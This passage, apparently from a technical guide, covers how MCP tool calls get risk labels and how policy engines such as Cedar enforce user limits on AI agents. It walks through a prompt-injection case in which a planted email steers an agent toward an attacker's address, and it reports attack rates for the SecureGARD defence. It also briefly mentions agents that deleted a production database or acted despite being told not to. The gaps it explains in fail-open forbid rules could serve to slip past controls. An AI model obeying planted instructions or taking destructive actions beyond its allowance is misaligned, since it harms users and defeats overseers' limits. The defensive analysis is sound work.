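Under Morrow's proposal, SEP-1862, the server labels single calls because it has the most information about its own tools. The proposal adds one message, tools/resolve, to MCP.

1. In its list of tools, the server marks run_query as resolvable.
2. The model writes a call to run_query, and the host holds it back.
3. The host sends the tool's name and the intended arguments to the server in a tools/resolve request.
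4. The server returns the tool's definition, with annotations that fit those arguments.
5. The host applies its rules to these annotations and runs the call, asks the user or refuses.

Here are the third and fourth steps for a lookup, adapted from the proposal's example and cut to the essentials:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/resolve",
  "params": {
    "name": "run_query",
    "arguments": { "query": "SELECT phone FROM customers WHERE id = 41" }
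  }
}
```

```json
{
  "tool": {
    "name": "run_query",
    "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true, "destructiveHint": false }
  }
}
```

If the host or the server doesn't support the message, the ordinary labels still apply. They describe the worst case, so the user gets a needless prompt rather than an unexpected harmful action. A host can also skip the request when the answer wouldn't matter, such as when the user has turned off prompts for that tool.

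The first draft returned only the annotations. A reviewer, findleyr, worried that MCP would end up with a separate preliminary check for every purpose, so Morrow changed the reply to the whole tool definition, which can later hold other information about the call. It could include the access rights that the call needs. At GitHub, a tool that can read both public and private repositories has to request access to private ones even if the user only wants a public one. The definition could also include a cost estimate, and something like that would suit place_order, but Morrow leaves both out of the current proposal. Another reviewer, connor4312, pointed out that the returned definition could contain a different schema for the arguments, which would make the arguments that the host has just sent invalid.

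The extra request takes time, so the proposal calls for answers within milliseconds. The server must also still work out what a query does, though its provider can at least find out whether purge_inactive_customers deletes anything. In *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, gyorgy points out that a server that gives deliberately false information in its list of tools can do so just as easily in reply to tools/resolve.

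Asking the server first can itself break a limit such as "nothing leaves the company". If an outside company runs the server for search_web, a host that asks the server whether it may send "redundancy terms Leeds office" has already sent those words. For limits on outgoing data, the host has to decide from what it already knows.

Morrow opened the proposal in November 2025, and it found a sponsor and became a draft in February 2026. At the end of November 2026, it was still not among the accepted and final proposals on Model Context Protocol's index, and the annotations interest group still listed labels that change between calls as an open question. Like the proposals for new annotations, it still has to pass the maintainers' vote, and it then needs a test that checks whether implementations follow it. Until then, splitting tools is the remedy that works with existing hosts, which is why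 gyorgy recommends it.

### Labels from HTTP methods

Many tools are thin wrappers around a web service, and each HTTP request they send already has a rough label, its method. GET fetches something, POST submits something, PUT replaces something and DELETE removes something. The HTTP standard calls GET "safe", meaning that a GET request should only retrieve data. A provider with 300 tools could therefore set readOnlyHint to true for every tool that sends only GET requests, and finish the labelling in an afternoon.

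Those labels are accurate only if the people who built the service followed the convention. In May 2005 Google released Web Accelerator, a program that made browsing feel faster by fetching linked pages before the user clicked. Gruber (2005) compared this to ordering one of everything from a take-out menu and then deciding what to eat. Following a link sends a GET request, so under the HTTP standard this prefetching should have been harmless.

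Soon afterwards, customers of the software company 37signals reported that pages in its organiser, Backpack, were "disappearing". Jason Fried's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005) explained that Backpack used ordinary links for deleting things, and Web Accelerator was following them. Passwords didn't prevent this, because the program ran on the computer of a user who had already signed in. The question "Are you sure you want to delete this?" didn't prevent it either, because a script on the page displayed the question when someone clicked, and Web Accelerator fetched the link without running the script. In the comments on Fried's post, one reader reported losing sales leads from a company database, and another reported being unable to stay signed in to webmail because the program kept following the sign-out link.

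In the same comments, people argued at length about who was to blame. Ryan Tomayko held that an application that deletes on GET is broken and that Google was following the standard. David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals replied that the standard says actions "SHOULD NOT" be triggered by GET, which allows exceptions for good reasons, and that many developers had thought a password was reason enough. Willison (2005) supported this reading in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* by citing the official definition of "SHOULD NOT". Another commenter noticed that Google's own Blogger used a plain link to delete comments.

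Tomayko was right about good practice, but as Hansson argued, a program in 2005 could not safely assume that developers followed it. Before Web Accelerator, a developer could put a deletion behind GET for years without trouble, because people clicked on such links only when they meant to. The mistakes came to light when software began to treat every GET request as safe. An MCP host that skips prompts for every tool backed by a GET request would be making the same assumption, so somebody should first test a sample of those tools on data that nobody needs.

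37signals blocked the prefetching with a few lines of code. According to Ian Bicking, a later version of Web Accelerator did not prefetch links with a question mark in the address, which often trigger actions. He thought it was unrealistic to expect owners to fix old, unmaintained applications.

OpenAI later based a default on the same signal, the HTTP method, but at much lower risk. Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users configure themselves, can call outside web services through "actions". OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* describes a flag, x-openai-isConsequential, that developers can set on an action. If the flag is true, ChatGPT asks the user before every call. If it is false, ChatGPT still asks but offers an "always allow" button. If the flag is missing, ChatGPT treats it as false for GET and true for every other method. Unlike Web Accelerator, ChatGPT therefore asks before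 running a GET action that deletes something, unless the user has already pressed "always allow".

Developers can also use the flag to correct the default. Microsoft 365 Copilot uses the same flag and default, and Microsoft gives two examples of corrections. One makes creating a reminder eligible for "always allow", although it uses POST, and the other withholds that button from a GET request that lists reminders. OpenAI has scheduled the standard retirement of custom GPTs for 11 December 2026.

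The HTTP method is a rough guide to labelling the office assistant's tools. send_mail and place_order would normally both use POST, so the method doesn't distinguish a message from a purchase. run_query would probably use POST too, even for a lookup, because GET has no standard way to include a long query in the request body. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, 2026), a standard from June 2026, adds a safe method that does have a body. A service that adopted it could distinguish lookups from changes, but only if it made sure that QUERY requests never change anything.

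StackOne, which sells ready-made connections between agents and business software, considers the HTTP method a poor proxy for a tool's effects once the tool performs several steps (*MCP Tool Annotations*, 2026). Instead, it declares one or more effects for each action (read, write, delete, search or execute) and computes the annotations from them. An action is read-only if all its effects are read or search, and destructive if any of them is delete. This rule is quick to apply and consistent across a large catalogue, but any mistake in it affects every action with the same effects. In StackOne's own example, run_query has the effect "execute", so the rule classes it as neither read-only nor destructive, whereas Google Cloud marks its general SQL tool as destructive. StackOne lets developers override the computed values, and a tool that runs arbitrary SQL needs such an override.

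### The checkout link

A tool can also do little itself but lead to something bigger. ManuelDario described such a tool in *Understanding the rejecting conditions on a ChatGPT App*, a post on OpenAI's forum, after his app was rejected for the fifth time. His get-checkout-link tool "creates or retrieves" a payment page at an outside provider for the plan the user has chosen. It places no order and charges nothing, and the user has to complete the purchase separately. The reviewers had objected that at least one tool's annotations didn't match its behaviour, but they hadn't named the tool.

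A reply signed Mark G. recommended readOnlyHint true, destructiveHint false and openWorldHint true. The second and third values are easy to defend. The reason given for the first was that the tool doesn't create or change data, but according to ManuelDario it may create a session with the payment provider. Hyunje_kim's app also had a tool that creates a session, on the developer's own server. Hyunje_kim had labelled it read-only and suspected that this was the label reviewers had rejected. Neither developer had reported an approval, so the threads don't establish what reviewers accept. OpenAI gives a clearer rule in its written instructions, which is that readOnlyHint should be true only when the tool "cannot change state". By that wording, a tool that creates a session is not read-only, even if the session is harmless.

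It is harder to decide whether get-checkout-link should also have the office assistant's "spends money" label, because the call spends nothing but its purpose is a purchase. The label should cover what the call does and anything that follows without a further decision. A person who opens the payment page and enters a card number makes a further decision, so get-checkout-link doesn't need the label. If the agent can fill in the page itself, the tool that submits the payment needs the label, because that is the last point at which a rule can stop the purchase.

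Under the same test, other cases need stricter labels. If the trash empties itself after a day, items are permanently lost without anyone making a further decision, so move_to_trash should be labelled "destructive". An email that accepts a supplier's quote commits the company as soon as it is sent, so that call to send_mail counts as spending money. If a checkout link charges a saved card as soon as anything opens it, creating the link is harmless, but a tool that only fetches web pages can make the purchase by opening it, much as Web Accelerator deleted pages by following links.

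## Shared action classes for tools from many providers

Someone can label the office assistant's eight tools in an hour. A company with 300 tools would have to make 900 decisions for the three labels "permanent loss", "spends money" and "sends data out", and another 300 whenever it added a label. Many of these decisions would be repeats, because providers may use different names for the same action, such as delete_file, remove_document and purgeItem.

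How much tools overlap depends on the area and on how overlap is measured. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) draws on 367,174 tools from five MCP registries and groups those that do the same job. Tools for sending email vary in name, and tools for placing orders vary in how their arguments are laid out. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) counts 58,915 distinct capabilities and finds that in some domains many tools implement the same one. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) finds no near-duplicates from different servers among 2,756 tools, but it measured how similar the tools' texts were, so two tools that do the same thing in different words would not count as duplicates.

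A program can't find equivalent tools by looking for similar text if providers describe them in very different words. The benchmark *ETOM* (2025) used a language model to compare pairs of tools and human reviewers to check the borderline cases.

A capability ontology, a formal set of action classes and their effects, records the result of such comparisons. Someone maps each tool to a class once. Labels and rules then apply to the class, so adding a label requires editing a few dozen classes instead of 300 tools.

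### Classes, effects and inheritance

An ontology has two parts. The TBox ("terminological box") is the schema, which holds general facts about classes, such as "permanent deletion is a kind of removal". The ABox ("assertional box") holds facts about particular things, such as "report.docx is in the trash". The TBox stays the same from task to task, while the ABox changes as the agent works.

Here is part of a possible TBox for the office assistant:

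```
ChangeData
  AddData
  RemoveData             rule: log the call
    MoveToTrash          effect: the user can restore the item
    DeletePermanently    effect: nobody can restore the item
                         rule: refuse
      EmptyTrash
      DropTable
```

The tool move_to_trash belongs to the class MoveToTrash, and delete_file belongs to DeletePermanently. Each class inherits the rules of the classes above it, so the policy engine logs calls to both tools but refuses only delete_file. If the company later adds a mail server with a tool called expunge_mailbox, someone maps it to the class EmptyTrash, and it inherits the refusal without a new rule for mail. The policy language Cedar has a simpler version, in which a rule can refer to a group of actions.

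Classes can also have preconditions, which must be true before the action runs. The company could require a recent backup before anyone drops a table, or a checked address before an email goes out. A label such as "destructive" can't express these conditions, because it describes the tool rather than the state of the backup or the address at the time of the call.

### The earlier attempt with web services

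Describing actions by preconditions and effects goes back to STRIPS, a planning system from 1971. In the early 2000s, researchers applied the idea to web services as part of their work on the Semantic Web, a plan to give web content machine-readable meaning so that software agents could use it.

*OWL-S* (Martin, Burstein and colleagues, 2004) proposed an ontology in which each provider describes its service by inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects. In its shop example, the precondition is a valid credit card, the inputs are the card number and expiry date, the output is a receipt, and the effect is a charge to the card. An agent with a spending limit would need to take that charge into account.

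In OWL-S, the provider writes a short profile to advertise the service and a detailed model for using it, but the two don't have to match. Martin and colleagues imagine a service that advertises itself as a travel agent but works like a bookshop. Both descriptions are valid, and the problem appears only when the service requests an ISBN from a customer who wants a flight. Martin and colleagues also leave it to the customer to verify any quality ratings the provider publishes. An MCP host has much the same problem today when it reads annotations from an unknown provider.

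Few providers wrote such descriptions. Pedrinaci and Domingue (2010), in *Toward the Next Wave of Services*, put the largest public collection at about 2,500, when one index alone listed 28,500 web services. They give three reasons:

- The descriptions were for a type of web service that companies used internally and seldom published on the open web.
- The approach added complex logic to standards that were already complex, and trained staff had to write most descriptions from scratch.
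- Somebody also had to write translations between the descriptions and the actual messages, and small changes in the data broke them.

The technical report *On the Integration of Services with the Web of Data* gives a shortage of good ontologies as another reason. Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025), in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, consider incentives the main problem for the Semantic Web as a whole, since annotation was expensive and no business model paid for it. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web and Software Agents*, blame the agents' lack of modern language processing. These explanations fit together, because a provider gains little from describing a service to agents that can't do much with the description. People did annotate web pages when they had something to gain. By 2016 more than 31 percent of pages carried Schema.org markup,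 which Pitkäranta and Hyvönen connect with the effort to rank well in search engines.

Some of these obstacles are now smaller. A language model can draft the mapping from a tool's description, and a company can map providers' tools to its own ontology without waiting for them or for a worldwide agreement. Petrova and colleagues describe the general change as a shift of meaning from annotated data into models. There is still a case for keeping the ontology instead of having a model judge each call, because people can inspect the classes, and once a tool has a class, the policy engine applies the same rule to it every time.

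### How SecureGARD decides on a call

*SecureGARD* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses an ontology to protect agents from prompt injection. Its TBox connects actions to states of the world through four relations.

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| requires | The state must hold before the action runs | Sending an email requires a verified recipient |
| establishes | A successful action makes the state true | Moving a file to the trash makes it restorable |
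| invalidates | A successful action makes the state false | Emptying the trash ends that |
| observes | The result can show whether the state holds | Looking up a contact shows the person's address |

In the SecureGARD case study, a user asks the agent to send payroll.pdf to Dora. An email in the mailbox contains planted text with an attacker's address and the claim that someone has already verified it. SecureGARD handles the agent's call as follows.

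1. *Grounding.* It maps the call to a semantic action. This consists of the action class (SendEmailAction), its effects, the role of each argument and the context, including where each argument came from.
2. *Boundary check.* It checks the action against limits derived from the user's request, the tools' capabilities and the sources of the arguments. One fixed rule forbids any action that changes something unless it serves the user's original goal or an accepted revision of the plan. An action outside the boundary is *forbidden*.
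3. *Requirements.* It looks up what the action requires in the TBox and compares this with the facts in the ABox. The ABox has no verified address for Dora, and the email's claim can't supply one, because only structured results of successful tool calls count as evidence. The call is therefore *waiting*.
4. *Recovery.* The agent may propose an action that fills the gap, within a fixed number of attempts. It looks Dora up in the contacts, and this lookup has to pass the same checks.
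5. *Second decision.* The contacts give a different address from the one in the call, so the call becomes *forbidden*. If the addresses had matched, it would have been *ready*, and the email would have gone out.

In symbols, let x be the grounded action, A the current facts and o the result of the call. SecureGARD computes the missing requirements M, and after a successful call it updates the facts:

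```
M     = Requires(x) − A
A_new = (A − Invalidates(x)) ∪ Establishes(x) ∪ Observes(x, o)
```

An action within the boundary is ready if M is empty and waiting otherwise. For example, moving report.docx to the trash adds the fact that the user can restore it. Restoring the file requires this fact, so that action is ready until someone empties the trash.

The middle decision, waiting, is useful because a yes-or-no check would either let the agent send the payroll file to an unverified address or force it to abandon the task.

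### Learning new requirements offline

Nobody can list every requirement in advance, so Xiong and colleagues use training runs to extend the TBox before they deploy the system. They discard failures caused by bad planning, broken tools or unreliable results. A language model then proposes new relations based on summaries of the remaining runs. If sending an email repeatedly fails without a verified recipient and succeeds with one, the model might propose that SendEmailAction requires VerifiedRecipient.

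A proposed revision must have support from several independent tasks and correct the failures that prompted it. It must also leave the ontology logically consistent, preserve a protected set of earlier conclusions and agree with runs that the model has not seen. If several revisions pass, SecureGARD takes the smallest. It then freezes the TBox, so nothing the agent reads while working on a task can change the rules. No revision can widen the boundary in step 2, so a bad proposal can make the agent less useful but can't give it new authority.

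### What SecureGARD achieved

The tests cover three benchmarks. AgentDojo has office, banking, Slack and travel tasks, ASB covers a range of agent scenarios, and AgentDyn has changing environments with unfamiliar tools. SecureGARD learned 24 relations from AgentDojo and used them unchanged on the other two. Each cell in the table gives two percentages, the first for an undefended agent and the second for the same agent with SecureGARD.

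| Model and benchmark | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | 67.4 → 58.8 | 37.3 → 61.6 | 27.3 → 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ASB | 51.7 → 34.8 | 37.7 → 32.5 | 49.1 → 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDyn | 46.7 → 20.0 | 35.7 → 22.5 | 50.0 → 0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, AgentDojo | 87.3 → 61.4 | 69.9 → 69.8 | 2.8 → 0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, ASB | 23.7 → 35.3 | 14.8 → 22.3 | 10.5 → 0 |
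| Qwen3.8-Flash, AgentDyn | 73.3 → 26.7 | 69.6 → 21.2 | 2.2 → 0 |

No attack succeeded in any of these settings, or in 1,908 attacked runs on AgentDojo with four random seeds. The loss in completed tasks varies a lot. On AgentDyn, the share of ordinary tasks the Qwen agent completed fell from almost three quarters to about a quarter, and the attacks this prevented had succeeded 2.2 percent of the time. An office would probably turn off a defence that blocked so much ordinary work. The paper describes the utility as competitive, which is fair compared with other defences. DRIFT, which also checks an agent's calls against rules, completed fewer tasks under attack in all six settings.

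ASB and AgentDyn are fairer tests than AgentDojo, because the AgentDojo scores may include tasks used to learn the ontology. Xiong and colleagues split AgentDojo into training, validation and test tasks, but they describe results that match those in the table as coming from all the tasks.

It is also unclear how much of the security comes from the ontology. A separate filter can alter suspicious parts of a tool's result before the agent reads it, and did so in 421 of 477 attacked AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o-mini. The agent proposed an action in line with the attack in only 38 runs. The checks rejected or deferred such an action in 13 of these, and the agent carried one out in 26 (some runs fall into both groups), but it never completed the attack. The filter probably accounts for most of the security here, but the ablations, which remove one part at a time, never remove the filter alone.

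| Part removed (AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini) | Effect on tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding to shared actions | Down 34.1 points without attacks, 29.3 under attack | – |
| Checking requirements against facts | Down 10.7 points under attack | 0.21% |
| Recovery from "waiting" | Down 8.3 points without attacks, 9.8 under attack | 0% |
| The rule that changes must serve the user's goal | Slightly up without attacks, down under attack | 1.7% |

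On AgentDojo, grounding and recovery mainly keep a defended agent useful, and the simple rule about the user's goal prevents more attacks than the reasoning about states. The ontology helped more on ASB, where the 24 learned relations reduced successful attacks from 4.3 percent to zero.

All three benchmarks test resistance to planted instructions, so the results don't show how well SecureGARD would enforce a standing limit such as "never delete anything for good", which an agent can break even when there is no attacker.

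### Generating the tools from the ontology

In *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*, Zhou, Butler and colleagues (2026) start from the classes and have a language model write a tool for each operation that the ontology allows, rather than mapping existing tools to classes. The model reads the TBox along with general instructions, writes the functions in Python and makes them available through an MCP server.

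The ontology covers chemistry, and the agent turns research papers into database entries. It can create or change entries only through the generated tools. A tool called create_temperature, for instance, checks the number and the unit before recording anything. If a call breaks a constraint, the tool returns an error with an explanation, and the agent tries again. The tools enforce only the formal constraints. The model receives plain-language comments, such as naming conventions, as guidance.

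The system scored an F1 of 0.826 on 30 papers about making metal-organic polyhedra, a type of cage-shaped molecule. F1 combines precision (how much of the output is right) and recall (how much of the right answer the output contains). The errors were often omissions. Every chemical the agent recorded as an ingredient was correct, but it found only 58 percent of the ingredients. When the researchers switched off the error messages, the agent recorded fewer complete steps of each recipe.

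This approach is attractive for the office assistant because the company can forbid a class of action without writing a rule. If the company's ontology includes MoveToTrash but not DeletePermanently, the generator produces no tool for permanent deletion. The company also has no tools from other providers to misclassify, provided that the generated code does what its class describes.

The office's files and mail, however, sit in systems that other companies run. A generated tool for MoveToTrash would have to call something on the file provider's server, and whoever writes that call has to know whether the provider's remove_document moves a file to the trash or destroys it. That person is still making the mapping decision, but in code. Zhou and colleagues fully controlled the database their tools wrote to. They tested one ontology on one set of papers and did not examine what happens when the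 ontology changes.

### When a tool lands in the wrong class

Suppose a provider offers clear_folder, described as "removes old items from a folder", but the tool deletes them permanently. If someone maps it to MoveToTrash, the policy engine lets it run. Choosing the wrong class gives the tool the wrong effects, preconditions and rules, whereas a single wrong label affects only the rules that use that label.

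Choosing a broader class when in doubt does not solve this, because a class inherits rules only from the classes above it. If clear_folder belonged to RemoveData, the policy engine would log each call but still allow it. It is safer to put the refusal on RemoveData and make MoveToTrash an exception, so that a tool is exempt only if someone has confirmed that the user can restore what it removes.

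Xiong and colleagues don't report how often grounding picks the right class. Their totals include the effects of any grounding errors, but don't separate tasks that failed because of grounding from tasks that failed because of bad planning.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of this mapping. Its categories have no hierarchy, but the mapping problem is the same. A language model read each tool's name, description and argument schema and assigned one or more types of action, such as "delete", "send" or "spend". On 100 unseen tools, it agreed with three human annotators on the main action 90 percent of the time, but on the complete set of actions only 69 percent of the time. A mapper that labels place_order as spending money but not as sending data out would enforce one of the user's limits and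 let the agent break another.

The model got the complete set of action classes right for 72.5 percent of all 120 tools, including 20 that were used to refine the instructions. Simpler methods did worse, with keyword matching at 43.3 percent and broad scopes such as "read", "write" and "admin" at 16.7 percent.

Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. Mapping errors let through 14 percent of the tools that the rule should have stopped and blocked 4 percent of those it should have allowed. If 50 of a company's tools delete data, a rule against deletion would miss about seven. The test set deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so error rates should be lower in an ordinary catalogue. Sending low-confidence cases to the user only reduced the misses from 14 to 11 percent, because most of the model's mistakes were high-confidence. Five of ten difficult tools received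 different action labels when the model classified each one ten times.

More documentation may not fix this. In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) had models infer preconditions, effects and risk levels for 100 invented tools. Given only the names, the models chose the right risk level 63 percent of the time. Descriptions raised this to 67 percent, and adding schemas and documentation brought no further gain. Schemas did raise the average F1 for preconditions, from 0.72 to 0.99. But the average for effects was 0.77 with documentation, lower than with the names alone. The best model reached 0.98 on effects when it also had records of the state before and after each call.

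The office can produce such a record for clear_folder by putting a file in a test folder, calling the tool and looking in the trash. One run would show that the tool's class is wrong, but not that the trash empties itself after a day. Babu and Iyer warn that real records may lack rare but important behaviour.

Some tools also do more than their category suggests. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) found that 787 of 4,806 MCP servers showed some ability to work with files despite being categorized as something else. This is a coarse signal because many programs routinely save files, but a rule that identified file tools by category would miss all 787.

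None of these figures measures how often a wrong class leads to a harmful call in real use. Yan's annotators saw the same descriptions as the model and did not run the tools, so a tool with an inaccurate description could count as correctly mapped. The study also left out deliberately misleading descriptions. Its mapper ignores the arguments of a call, so it maps run_query the same way for lookups and deletions. SecureGARD grounds each call separately, which should handle run_query better, but its error rate has not been measured.

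A person therefore has to check the mapping, most carefully for tools outside the refused classes. If someone maps a harmless tool to DeletePermanently, a user will complain the first time the policy engine blocks it, but nobody will notice that clear_folder is wrongly mapped to MoveToTrash until they need one of the files it deleted.

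## Writing limits as rules over labels

Once tools have labels, directly or through a class in an ontology, a policy engine can use them to apply the user's limits. It often sits in a gateway, a program between the host and the servers, and a call then goes through these steps:

1. The model writes a tool call, and the host sends it to the gateway.
2. The gateway looks up the tool's labels and sends them to the policy engine, along with the call's arguments and the identity of whoever is making the call.
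3. The engine evaluates the rules and returns "allow" or "deny".
4. The gateway forwards an allowed call to the server. For a denied call it returns an error, which the model reads like any other result.

Steps 2 to 4 do not depend on the model's judgement. When Summer Yue's agent filled its context window, it apparently lost her instruction not to act. A rule in a gateway is outside the text the model reads, so neither a long inbox nor a planted instruction can remove it. AWS makes a similar argument for its own engine, which checks calls outside the agent's code and so works the same way however the agent is built.

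The policy engine can only check calls that reach it, though. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database called the hosting provider directly, so the call would not have passed through a gateway for MCP tools. Model Context Protocol describes annotations as one of several inputs to a policy engine, and recommends network controls or sandboxing where a company needs a guarantee.

### Permit, forbid and default deny

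Cedar is an open-source policy language from AWS, and several products for controlling agents use it. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) present it as a way to keep access rules out of an application's code. The application calls Cedar's engine to check whether a request is authorized, then carries out the request or returns an error.

A Cedar rule either permits or forbids the requests that match it. The engine combines the rules as follows:

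- If any forbid rule matches, the answer is deny.
- If no forbid rule matches and at least one permit rule does, the answer is allow.
- If nothing matches, the answer is deny. This is called default deny.

The order of the rules makes no difference, and no permit rule can override a forbid rule. Someone checking whether the assistant can permanently delete files can therefore stop reading at a forbid rule that covers it. Cedar's developers checked these properties with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and they test the working engine against the verified model. The proof covers how the engine combines rules, but a rule can still fail to express what the user meant.

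Cedar denies calls by default, so an engine with only the rule "never delete anything for good" would refuse every call. Somebody also has to write down what the agent may do. People usually give instructions the other way around, and a human assistant who hears only that rule will assume that everything else is fine.

### The four parts of a request

| Part | Meaning | For the office assistant |
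|---|---|---|
| principal | Who is making the request | The assistant |
| action | The operation | Calling a tool |
| resource | What the operation applies to | The tool, with its labels as attributes |
| context | Other facts about this request | The call's arguments, and whether the user has approved it |

Each tool can also be an action of its own, and labels can then be action groups. If someone puts delete_file and run_query in a group with the name permanentLoss, a single line forbids both:

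```cedar
forbid (principal, action in Action::"permanentLoss", resource);
```

Adding a tool to a group changes the effect of every rule that mentions the group. Redpanda, a data platform company, uses Cedar to control access to agents and their tools. According to its *Manage Access Policies* (2026), the product will not save a permit rule for an action group unless the rule also specifies the type of resource, because the permission would otherwise widen silently as the group grew. Forbid rules have no such requirement, because blocking too much is safer than allowing too much.

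### Three of the user's sentences in Cedar

The rules below treat tools as resources. Suppose the gateway supplies three labels for each of the eight tools, and each label is always set to true or false. The tool provider supplies readOnlyHint, and the company has added permanentLoss and spendsMoney.

```cedar
// Look: "look at anything you like"
permit (principal, action == Action::"call_tool", resource)
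when { resource.readOnlyHint };

// Loss: "never delete anything for good"
forbid (principal, action == Action::"call_tool", resource)
when { resource.permanentLoss };

// Spend: "ask me before you spend more than 50 dollars"
permit (principal, action == Action::"call_tool", resource)
when {
  resource.spendsMoney &&
  (context.approved ||
   context.quantity * context.unitPriceCents <= 5000)
};

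// Office: ordinary work with files and mail
permit (principal, action == Action::"call_tool", resource)
when { resource in [Server::"files", Server::"mail"] };
```

The user never stated the last rule, but without it, default deny would stop the assistant from sending mail or moving a file to the trash.

The spending rule needs both a label and arguments. The label identifies place_order and any other tool that buys things, and the arguments give the total price. The amounts are in cents because Cedar's ordinary comparison operators accept only whole numbers, and decimals need a separate function.

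Here is what happens to a call to each of three tools, with the order tried again after the user has agreed to it.

| Call | Permits that match | Forbids that match | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| list_files | Look, Office | None | Allow |
| delete_file | Office | Loss | Deny |
| place_order, five boxes of pens at 12 dollars | None, because 6,000 cents is over the limit | None | Deny |
| The same order with approved set to true | Spend | None | Allow |

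The second row shows why forbid rules have to override permit rules. The Office rule permits delete_file because it is on the company's file server, and only the Loss rule stops it.

Cedar has no "ask" result, so in this design, when the engine denies a call to a tool that spends money, the host shows the user an approval prompt. If the user agrees, the host repeats the request with approved set to true. The host has to set that value itself, because if it came from the call's arguments, the agent could approve its own orders.

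The software company Docker also uses Cedar in its gateway, which has a built-in way to ask the user for approval. According to Docker's *MCP policy reference*, an administrator places the annotation `@requireApproval` above a permit. When a call matches that permit and no forbid rule, the gateway sends the user a question through MCP's elicitation feature. If the host can't show the question, the gateway denies the call.

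This is convenient but easy to get wrong. Annotations in Cedar don't affect evaluation, so they work only if the surrounding product recognises them. Docker recognises only the exact name `@requireApproval`. It would treat a permit headed `@requireConfirmation` as an ordinary permit, so an order for a 900-dollar chair would go through without approval.

The question may not help much either, because it includes the reason the administrator wrote in the rule but not the call's raw arguments. A user could be approving "an order above 50 dollars" without seeing the price. Docker's *MCP access policies* also warns that a host running without a person can answer the question itself, and recommends forbid rules for anything that must never happen.

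The engine evaluates each request separately, so ten orders of 40 dollars would all pass. A daily limit requires a record of earlier calls. Most rules about what an agent may do after reading private data also require one. Stacklok's chief executive, Craig McLuckie, lists such rules among those companies want.

### A forbid rule that does not fire

The rules above work only while every tool has every label. Suppose the file provider renames delete_file to remove_file. The company had attached its permanentLoss label to the old name, so the new one arrives without it. The agent calls remove_file, and the engine evaluates the rules:

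1. The Office rule matches, because remove_file is on the file server.
2. The Loss rule tries to read permanentLoss, which doesn't exist for this tool. In Cedar this is an error.
3. Cedar skips the rule with the error.
4. One permit matches and no forbid does, so the answer is allow, and the file is gone for good.

Cedar's documentation is explicit about step 3. Its security guide states that Cedar ignores a policy with an error when it makes the decision, and its reference on operators warns that a forbid policy "might unexpectedly fail to block access". In the source code for version 4.11.0, the engine's only way of handling an error is to skip the policy, although a comment mentions that the developers debated others. One of the engine's tests combines a policy that permits everything with a forbid policy that reads a missing value, and the expected decision is allow.

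The usual advice is to check that an attribute exists before reading it, with Cedar's `has` operator. Here is the Loss rule with that check:

```cedar
forbid (principal, action == Action::"call_tool", resource)
when { resource has permanentLoss && resource.permanentLoss };
```

The error is gone, but remove_file still gets through. The first half of the condition is false, so Cedar never reads the second half and the rule doesn't match. A working version has to refuse every tool except those that somebody has marked as safe:

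```cedar
forbid (principal, action == Action::"call_tool", resource)
unless { resource has permanentLoss && resource.permanentLoss == false };
```

Cedar can check rules before anyone uses them. For this it needs a schema, a description of the attributes that each kind of thing can have. In the schema, the company would declare the label like this:

```json
"permanentLoss": { "type": "Boolean", "required": false }
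```

The validator reports an error in the original rule because the rule reads an optional label without first checking that it is present. It accepts the other two rules.

| Version of the Loss rule | Validator | Call to remove_file without the label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Rejects it | Allowed, because Cedar skips the rule |
| With `has`, under `when` | Accepts it | Allowed, because the rule doesn't match |
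| With `has`, under `unless` | Accepts it | Refused |

The validator reports the missing check but doesn't detect the mistake behind it. An administrator who responds by adding the check could easily end up with the second version, which looks correct and produces no warnings. The only way to discover the mistake is to test the rule on a tool without the label.

The validator also relies on the schema. If the company leaves out `"required": false`, the schema marks the label as required for every tool, and the original rule passes validation. Cedar can check incoming data against the schema, which would show that remove_file lacks the label, but only if the gateway requests the check. Validating rules is optional, and Cedar will evaluate rules that would fail validation.

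Even a validated rule can raise an error in Cedar. For example, the validator does not check for multiplications that give a number too large for 64 bits. This is one reason to write the spending limit as a permit. If an error makes Cedar skip a permit, the order fails, but if it makes Cedar skip a forbid rule, the order may go through. A shop would presumably reject an order large enough to cause this error anyway, but a call that lacks a unit price causes the same kind of error.

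The safe version requires permanentLoss to be explicitly set to false for list_files, place_order and every other harmless tool, and it blocks each new tool until someone labels it. If labels are often missing, it could block a lot of tools.

### Skipping the rule or refusing the call

There is a reasonable argument for skipping a forbid rule that produces an error. If the error always led to a denial, one careless rule could block far more than its author intended. Redpanda's product does deny in this case. Its documentation explains that, without a check that a tag exists, a rule against reading agents tagged as subject to export controls would block access to every untagged agent.

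For an agent that can delete files, denial still seems the better default. People notice an overly strict rule within minutes, but a skipped forbid rule only once something is missing. Cerbos, a policy engine with its own rule format, has moved toward this default. According to Cerbos, the engine used to skip a deny rule whose condition caused an error, version 0.54 logs such errors, and from version 0.55 it applies the deny.

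Users of Cedar can add this behaviour themselves. One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) describes a forbid rule meant to keep people off an administrator's endpoint unless they connect from the right network. The application left out the network value instead of setting it to false, which caused an error, so Cedar skipped the rule and allowed the connection. Cedar's response also listed the error, and the post suggests that an application could refuse whenever an allow comes with errors. This would stop remove_file under the original Loss rule, but not under the version with `has` and `when`, which produces no error.

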